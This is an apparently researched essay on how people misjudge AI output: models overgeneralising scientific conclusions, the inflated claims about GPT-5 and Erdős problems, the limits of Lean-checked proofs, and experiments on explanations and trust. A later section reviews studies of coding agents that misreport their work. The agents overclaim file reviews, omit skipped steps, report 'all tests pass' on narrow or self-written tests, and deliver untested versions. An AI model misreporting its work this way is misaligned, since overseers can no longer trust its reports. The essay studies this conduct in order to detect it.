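They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The original texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Two coders marked each original and summary as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of the three wider forms. Across all the models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were about twice those for the original abstracts.

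The average hides large differences between models. The table below covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalised conclusion before being summarised. Some models received only the plain request for a summary. Others also received a request to work "step by step" and one not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
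| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline range of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 is the rise above the original 20%. They conclude that the Claude models stayed close to their sources and recommend them for summarising science. The evidence supports this well for Claude 2 but less so for Claude 3.7, which doubled the share of generalised conclusions. That increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5's increase, larger by only one summary, counts as significant (p = 0.047). Neither result is significant by the stricter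 threshold of 0.025 that the paper sets for this analysis. The two models behaved almost identically, and both probably widened some claims.

The paper also reports that newer models overgeneralised more, though this pattern didn't hold in every model family. The share rose from 51% for Llama 2 to 89% for Llama 3.3, which the researchers ran at the same settings. It also rose across the three Claude models, but in the GPT family it rose and then fell.

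When GPT-4 Turbo was given a plain request to summarise 200 abstracts, it turned a quantified conclusion into a generic claim in 51 cases and past tense into present in 41, but turned a description into a recommendation in only 5. If other kinds of report follow this pattern, the manager will more often read "discounts raise retention" than "offer discounts", and will infer the recommendation herself.

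Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise new medical research for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised claim were 4.85 times as high in model summaries of the same 100 articles as in the specialists' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

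An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the specialists' summaries contained a generalised conclusion (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or a chance of 55%. That is less than three times 20%, although the paper's abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely". The ratio also depends on which models are included. The paper's coefficients translate into odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek, and four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 systems. The specialists' summaries were also an unusually strong baseline, because specialists writing for colleagues have less reason to exaggerate than press officers and marketing departments.

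### Asking for accuracy

Telling models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of DeepSeek's summaries with generalised conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 was the exception, with its share falling from 31% to 24%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The models may instead have treated "inaccuracies" as meaning false facts, which a generic does not obviously contain. The experiment tested only one sentence of instruction, so it doesn't show what would happen if a manager made a much more specific request, such as for claims only about the customers in the data, in the past tense and with the numbers.

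Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, worked better. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Many chat websites do not let users change this setting, so the manager may need a technical colleague to do it.

### Faithful to the source, or true

The standard throughout this work is fidelity to the source. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the original conclusions were justified. Of all 200 abstracts, 54% already contained a generalised conclusion, and a model that repeated it counted as faithful even if the study had been too small to support it. A model that widened a conclusion counted as overgeneralising even if a dozen other studies supported the wider claim. Hedged sentences could also count as overgeneralising, because "The findings suggest that aspirin works" is still wider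 than "aspirin worked in these patients".

The rates therefore measure how often models widen claims, and an unknown share of the widened claims will be true. The standard is also hard to apply to the retailer's report, which summarises a table of purchases, so there is no abstract to compare it with. Someone who understood the data would first have to write down the narrowest conclusion it justifies.

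There seems to be no published replication with models released in 2026. The study tested the newest of its ten models in March 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Its method would be easy to repeat. The variation from Claude 2 to Llama 3.3 is a good reason not to assume that any one model today does or doesn't overgeneralise.

### How people and models read the same conclusions

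The coders classified sentences, but a broad sentence doesn't mislead readers who mentally narrow it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how people interpret such sentences. The participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Six were bare generics, six were in the past tense and six contained a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". The researchers varied which conclusions appeared in which form to compare different wordings of the same finding.

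Participants rated each conclusion on three five-point scales: generalisability, from "only to the people studied" to "all people"; credibility, or how believable the conclusion seemed; and impact, or how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each did the same task 50 times. The table shows the average change in ratings when a conclusion was not a bare generic, across all participants and both models.

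| Scale | Past tense instead of generic | Hedged instead of generic |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The past tense narrowed the apparent scope by about a third of a point without making the conclusions less believable. Hedging narrowed it almost as much but made them slightly less believable. The analysis combined "might" with "the study suggests that", so it can't show which phrase was responsible. In a separate question about how best to report a result, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests", and several complained that "might" conveyed almost nothing. Only 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its runs, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use, while DeepSeek chose it in 4%.

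Averaged over the three wordings, the groups differed from laypeople as follows:

| Group | Generalisability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Researchers in the two fields read the conclusions more narrowly than laypeople, and both models rated them as broader and much more credible. People with advanced degrees in other subjects did not differ significantly from laypeople, which points towards knowledge of the field rather than education in general, but there were only 39 of them. (Why specialists read differently is the subject of a later section.)

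The differences between people were modest, at half a point or less on a five-point scale, and depended on the wording. When a conclusion changed from a generic statement to the past tense, psychologists lowered their generalisability rating by 0.49 points more than laypeople did. Given the overall average, this implies that laypeople lowered theirs by only about a quarter of a point.

Peters and colleagues give nearly the same group differences for generics alone as for all three wordings together, which is hard to reconcile with psychologists' much larger drop for the past tense. The published figures are probably averages over the wordings, in which case psychologists rated generics only about 0.10 below laypeople and past-tense conclusions about 0.59 below. Either way, the gap between psychologists and laypeople was widest for the past tense.

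This weakens one of the 2025 paper's recommendations, that developers make models report results in the past tense. A specialist who reads "discounts raised retention" will probably take it as a statement about one study. A layperson may read it almost as broadly as "discounts raise retention", and would need the sample and region stated.

A high generalisability rating in this experiment could mean that a participant believed the finding applied to everyone, or only that the sentence claimed it did. The researchers did not ask which findings people already knew, and a biomedical researcher who has read the trials on statins brings that knowledge to the rating. Participants also saw the conclusions without the rest of the articles, although many people encounter research this way in a model's summary. The fifty runs of ChatGPT-5 are repeated samples from one system, so they show how stable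 its ratings are but do not represent fifty readers. Its high ratings could help explain why models write so many generics, but rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, and this study tested only rating.

### Open problems that had already been solved

Experts can also make a claim broader than the work behind it, and several did so publicly within days in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the more than one thousand problems left by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. OpenAI researchers had been using GPT-5 to work on the problems the site marked "open".

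eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reconstructs the posts that followed. The first credited GPT-5 with dealing with problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Next, Mark Sellke wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". With the loss of "listed as", a statement about a website became one about the state of mathematics. "Found solutions" did the rest, because it can mean locating a proof in a library or inventing one.

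Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found published papers that he had not known about. The Decoder reports that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Marcus quotes Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, who later explained that he had been excited about help with navigating existing knowledge, not about a model discovering new results by itself.

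GPT-5's actual contribution was useful, because old papers can be hard to find when their authors used different terms or did not know that they had answered one of Erdős's questions. Some of the reaction overreached in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming "fuzzier", but a badly worded post is weak evidence for that.

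Models have since produced new results. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026) recounts how ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and how mathematicians checked the argument before the announcement. Bloom later chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two, with a budget of $300 per problem. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of that standard. "AI solves open Erdős problems" is therefore now true as a general statement, but it doesn't specify how many, so a reader could take it to mean five problems or five hundred.

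### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Some mathematicians and AI companies now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's definitions and axioms, and readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. This guarantee is far stronger than any available for a business report, but it covers only the exact statement in the file.

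In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, to produce a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{d_i - 1} \ge 1$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum with one term for each $d_i$, where that term has only the digits 0 and 1 in base $d_i$. For example, 100 = 82 + 17 + 1, where 82 is 10001 in base 3, 17 is 101 in base 4, and 1 is 1 in base 7.

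Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists two formal versions. In the easier one, which Aristotle solved, the chosen numbers may end in 1. In the harder one, each chosen number must be divisible by $d_i^k$ for some fixed $k$ of at least 1, so its last $k$ digits in base $d_i$ are zeros. The harder version also requires that the $d_i$ share no factor above 1. If all the $d_i$ were multiples of 3, every sum would be too, so no sum could equal 100.

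That one difference in the digits makes the first version short work. A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base $d$ is a sum of different powers of $d$, so the task is to add up powers from a pool that contains 1, $d$, $d^2$ and so on for every base. A known result, Brown's criterion, covers such pools. Put the numbers in order, starting from 1. If each is at most one more than the total of those before it, sums from the pool reach every positive whole number. Take any power $x$ in the pool, and for each base let $d^m$ be its first power that is at least $x$. The smaller powers of that base add up to

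$$1 + d + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m - 1}{d - 1} \ge \frac{x - 1}{d - 1}$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least $x - 1$, because the fractions $1/(d_i - 1)$ sum to at least 1. So $x$ is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, and the criterion applies. In the harder version, the pool has no 1s, so this argument fails at the first number.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Bloom explained that the AI's proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure collections of problems in 1997. But the original 1996 paper posed a harder version, and the AI's proof appeared to establish nothing about it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version all along and written it down wrongly. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician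 Terence Tao, who noted that Erdős had omitted a key condition and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

Several steps lie between Erdős's question and a reader's belief that an AI has answered it, and Lean checks one of them:

| Step | Does Lean check it? | Problem 124 |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes down the intended question | No | Two later texts omit a condition from the 1996 paper |
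| Someone translates the text into Lean | No | Alexeev believed the translation was faithful to the website |
| The proof establishes the Lean statement | Yes | The proof is valid |
| The result is new | No | It follows from a known criterion, but nobody seems to have noticed |
| The result is difficult or important | No | Bloom compared it to a competition problem |

An error can enter at any of the unchecked steps. With problem 480, it entered in the translation. According to Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on a mistake in the formal statement. With problem 75, the flaw was in Erdős's own published wording, so even a perfect translation would not have helped.

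Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the best evidence of how common such mismatches are. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems marked "open". It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a second AI component selected 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians were able to give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

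| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

If Lean had checked all 200 arguments and correctly separated the valid ones from the flawed ones, it would have passed 63. Of those, 50 (79%) would not have answered the question Erdős was asking, so someone who knew only that a proof was valid would usually have been wrong to conclude that it solved the intended problem. These problems are an unusual sample, because a question that has stayed open for decades is more likely than most to be badly worded, and Aletheia had not received the website's definitions. This mismatch is much less likely for a textbook theorem with an agreed formal statement.

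Whoever publishes a proof can reduce the risk by stating its scope. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, includes a proof of one form of the result against the unit distance conjecture. Its description lists the axioms used and notes that no step is missing and that the theorem is weaker than another version of the same problem. Similarly, on Lean's public leaderboard, software verifies the solutions, but new problem statements go through a careful review before they join the benchmark.

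People also have to check whether a result is new. Of the 13 meaningful answers in the Aletheia study, five repeated solutions that Aletheia had found in the literature, and three matched published solutions that the researchers found later. The other five seemed new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues had at one point counted nine answers as new, but they removed four as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. They removed none of the four because of a mathematical error.

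## How readers misjudge what was checked

A Lean file at least shows which statement the checker accepted. Most model output comes with something less precise, such as an explanation, a link, or the reasoning trace the model generated before its answer. Readers often take these as signs that the answer has passed a check. Whether they are right depends mostly on what they can do with the material.

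### Reasons a reader can test

Suppose the model supports "Discounts raise retention" with one of two explanations. One is that discounts make customers feel valued, so they are less inclined to try a competitor. The other is that 408 of the 600 customers with discounts were still buying in the autumn, against 360 of the 600 without. The manager can count the customers in the sales records, and if she finds 350 instead of 408, something is wrong. The explanation about feeling valued makes the claim plausible, but she has no way to test it, and it would read just as well if the discounts had done nothing.

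An explanation is evidence for an answer only to the extent that it is likelier to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. For an explanation or a passed check $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(E\mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})+P(E\mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

In an invented example, an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, reading a convincing explanation should raise a reader's estimate from 70% to only 71%. If 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would pass a recount, a passed recount should raise the estimate from 70% to 92%.

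A detailed explanation from a person is a fairly good sign that they did the work, because inventing one for a wrong answer takes effort, but a model can easily invent one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) prepared an experiment by asking ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct. It did so every time, and nine of the 12 explanations contained no internal contradiction.

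Readers are also poor judges of whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed people answers from the model DeepSeek R1, some with R1's reasoning trace and some with a justification that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. People rated the trace helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer in 56.5% of cases and the justification in 83.0%, although V3 had played no part in producing the answer. Even a genuine trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer. A trace is most useful when it contains a step the reader can repeat, such as substituting a solution into the original equation.

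### Two studies of explanations with different results

The false-trust figures given earlier for bare answers and reasoning traces came from two of the five groups in Palod and colleagues' study. The participants were all high-school graduates, because the researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation of a problem but could not solve it themselves. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers to problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

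| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

(The paper gives slightly different acceptance rates in another table, but the pattern is the same.)

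Palod and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The trace mainly led people to accept more right answers. The one-sided justification raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. False trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to those participants' limited knowledge.

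The paper also says that giving arguments for and against was the only format that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summary format did both too. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the 7-point advantage of arguments for and against over no explanation is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The safest reading is that people accepted roughly half the wrong answers whatever they saw.

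Feeling that they had understood did not keep people from misjudging answers. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty university students in four groups of 20 each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six right and four wrong. "Recovery" means rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one.

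| Shown with the model's answer | Agreement when right | Recovery when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with the model's explanations did better than the model's own 60%. The rise in recovery amounts to 38 of 80 judgements against 22, which is a sizeable effect from a small sample. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

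One likely reason for the difference is that the students could check what they read. An LSAT logic question sets out a short argument in ordinary language, so a reader can compare each sentence of an explanation with it. A problem from the engineering exam may need a page of calculus that the participants had never learned.

The explanations also differed in which answer options they covered. Cohen and colleagues' prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every option, so when the model chose wrongly, students still had a few words about the right option to compare with its choice. That is closer to Palod and colleagues' two-sided format than to their one-sided one. This difference in coverage is probably not the full explanation, because the expert explanations came from a set that also covered right and wrong options, and recovery with them was lower.

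Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only its best choice. People who read its explanations agreed with 84.2% of right answers but recovered from just 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest recovery of any kind of AI help in that experiment. The differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a pattern back into shapes. But the model, the task and the number of options explained all differed from the earlier experiment, so it is unclear which mattered most.

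In another of their puzzle studies, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

The exam and LSAT results are closer than the headlines suggest. In both, explanations made people more willing to accept right answers, but people with explanations still failed on about half the wrong ones. The LSAT result is somewhat more impressive because the students had to find the right option as well as reject the wrong one.

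### Links, passages and contradictions

A link lets a reader check an answer against a source outside the model. Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults answer eight obscure factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong |
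|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

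People clicked on a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them. Links alone also raised people's confidence in their final choice, by about one point out of seven when Theta was right and half a point when it was wrong. Much of this added confidence therefore came from links people hadn't opened. The researchers found that all the links were real, relevant and generally accurate, which is unusual. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some answers had random citations. People who checked those citations trusted the answers no more than answers without any, so opening a useless link seems to remove its effect.

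In everyday use, chatbots often mention research without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 chatbot replies and found wording that invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9% of them, but a web address in only 1.33%. The method for detecting such wording was right about two-thirds of the time, so the first figure would fall to about 21%. The saved conversations may also have lost some links. Even so, a manager who reads "industry research shows that discounts raise retention" will usually have no research to look up.

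An explanation can also help readers notice a wrong answer if it contains a contradiction. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictions like this than on wrong answers with no explanation. Only three of the questions had such contradictions, so the finding may partly depend on those particular questions.

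Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people verify details that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. Each of 162 people judged 15 details, about 30% of which the AI had got wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the detail, and the third had only a model's explanation.

| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Details accepted | Wrong details accepted (implied) |
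|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the details were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the accuracy column alone does not show the problem. People with explanations accepted nearly all the right details, which almost made up for the wrong ones they also accepted. For a firm that relies on its staff to catch errors, the explanation was by far the worst of the three.

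Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. Participants took a one-sided argument as the result of a check, and they could not have known the difference. The passages worked better because they left the judgement to the reader. For longer answers such as lists and summaries, accuracy was significantly higher with the full article than with the explanation, and accuracy with the passages fell in between.

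Readers find gaps harder to spot than contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one picture with a short moral scenario and a model's verdict and reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
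| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

The true detection rate for missing steps is probably lower than 39.4%, because 15.5% of people reported an error where none existed. Leaving out a step only lowered agreement with the verdict from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Confident phrasing such as "without doubt" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral phrasing, but did not measurably change agreement or trust. These rates may not carry over to sales figures, which leave less room for argument than moral scenarios, but missing steps are probably hard to notice in both.

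### What an agent's final report can hide

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task. It opens files, runs programs, changes things and then writes a report on what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that software developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, so the report becomes their main account of the work. The developer then has to judge what the agent did as well as the answer it gave. The table gives invented examples from an agent working for the retailer.

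| What is missing | Sentence in the report | What the agent did | Detail that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skipped step | "I reviewed the purchase records" | Opened 9 of the 12 monthly files | Number of files opened |
| A substitute | "68% of customers stayed" | Could not open the autumn sales file, so counted website logins | Source and definition of "stayed" |
| A narrow test | "I checked the totals" | Recalculated the totals for one shop out of 40 | Which shops it checked |
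| An unconfirmed assumption | "The two groups are comparable" | Assumed that the shop gave out discounts at random | The assumption, and who could confirm it |
| A later change | "I verified the figures" | Verified them, then changed the dates included | Order of the check and the change |

Several of these sentences are true on a generous reading, which makes the omissions hard to call lies and just as hard to find. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use three categories for agents that fail to open every file they were asked to review. With nine of 12 files opened, "I read nine of the twelve files" would be an admission, "I reviewed the purchase records" an omission, and "I read all twelve files" an overclaim. The researchers count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. (How often agents write such reports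 is a matter for a later section.)

Smyth and colleagues used a lenient test for whether an agent had opened a file. A single line found nowhere else was enough, so an agent could pass after barely looking at the contents. They also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Anyone who relied on such a report would have been misled about how much was reviewed, and the review itself would have been less thorough.

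An agent can also pass parts of a job to other agents and include their results in its report. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Claude model Opus 5 can relay what those agents report without verifying it. The final report may therefore describe something as checked only because another model reported that it was.

One of Yang and colleagues' cases shows an assumption that nobody confirmed. A developer's program failed because its database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and reported that this ensured the tables would exist in time. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent had made the change it described, but the change had no effect because the code split the instructions for creating the tables into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did.

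Yang and colleagues sorted 339 disputed statements of this kind and found that 69.3% overstated success. The others misreported what the agent had seen, credited a result to the wrong evidence, or gave a faulty technical explanation. The collection contains only statements that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. It excludes omissions that no user noticed, and Park and colleagues' results suggest there could be many. The developer at least had an error message, which a manager reading about retention would not have. A later section covers business users who miss errors in data analyses.

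### What "all tests pass" leaves out

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the retailer asks an agent for code that takes 10% off orders above £50, and the agent writes code that takes 10% off every order.

| Order | Correct price | Price from the code | Is there a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £90 | £90 | Yes |
| £60 | £54 | £54 | Yes |
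| £40 | £40 | £36 | No |

An agent correctly reports that all tests pass, but the shop's code will undercharge everyone who spends £50 or less. The tests cover only orders above £50 and would pass with or without this fault, so passing them, however many there are, is no evidence that the fault is absent.

When an agent reports that all tests passed, "all" means only the tests that ran. *AgentLens* (2026) includes a set of 32 reviews of agents' work, and at least ten of them recorded failures in checking. Some agents reported that every check passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing. Others ran a narrower set of checks than the user requested.

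Passing tests can also mislead readers when the agent wrote the tests. If the agent misunderstood the discount rule, it may write a test that expects £36 for a £40 order, and the code will pass that too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. The task called for new tests, so these edits are not a sign of cheating. A screen for weakened tests flagged 45 steps, apparently because the agent had removed a line that checked a result, which can be legitimate when the required behaviour has changed. For the two agents whose tool use the author could read, the tests had run before the final message in all 288 steps. So "all tests pass" may well describe a real run of tests that the agent wrote or changed.

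An agent may deliver a different version from the one that passed its tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with records of what they did. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A one-line edit after the last test can be harmless or break the program, and readers can't tell which from the report.

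Test results also depend on the conditions under which the tests run. The agent might have used a stand-in for the retailer's payment service, and the real service might reject the orders. Yang and colleagues require evidence to match a claim in its object, conditions and state, which here means the delivered code, the real payment service and the current version of both. Passing tests can meet that standard. They would be strong evidence if the retailer's staff wrote them from the discount rules, included orders on both sides of £50, and had an automatic system run them on the delivered code with the real service. Even then, they could not show that the retailer meant the threshold to be £50, just as Lean cannot show that a formal statement is the one Erdős had in mind.

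A more useful report might read: "I ran the 20 existing tests and two that I wrote on the final version, and all 22 passed. No test covers an order of £50 or less, and I used a stand-in for the payment service." The manager can act on that without reading code, by putting through a £40 order and checking the price.

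## When readers act on wrong output

The manager who planned a discount scheme from one report will probably read another next month. If the first misled her, she should be warier of the second. Experiments with repeated advice suggest she will be, but only if someone tells her the first was wrong.

### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust to an adviser's reliability. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers instructed it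 to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong.

In the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. After each conversation, some participants received feedback showing the correct answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

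| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure, adviser right or wrong | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: same as experiment 1 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct, adviser wrong | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: same question type | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, adviser right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

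The third experiment is the best test of feedback, because the researchers assigned it at random. With feedback, people followed 67% of the advice from the adviser that had always been right and 21% from the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed 38% and 48%. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.351), so the advisers' records had no detectable effect on whose advice people followed when they got no feedback.

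The fifth piece of advice in that experiment was always false, and it contradicted the correct answer the participant was most confident in. The 67% therefore gave up a correct answer because a previously reliable adviser contradicted it. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but apparently made them more likely to follow the good adviser's first mistake.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and that people then lose it rather than gain it. The high starting trust is well supported. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time. The claim that people then lose trust is less well supported, since feedback on a good record seems to have raised reliance from 38% to 67% in the third experiment, and an exploratory comparison in the fourth found a rise from 74% to 90%.

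### Why feedback is the working part

The design explains much of the result without feedback. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, with high confidence in all four. Since there were only two options, an adviser's record looked like this from the participant's side:

| Participant's own answer | Adviser that is always right | Adviser that is always wrong |
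|---|---|---|
| Right, on two questions | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Wrong, on two questions | Disagrees | Agrees |

Both advisers agree twice and disagree twice, so someone who doesn't know which of their own answers are right can't tell the two records apart by counting agreements. Feedback tells them which answers were right.

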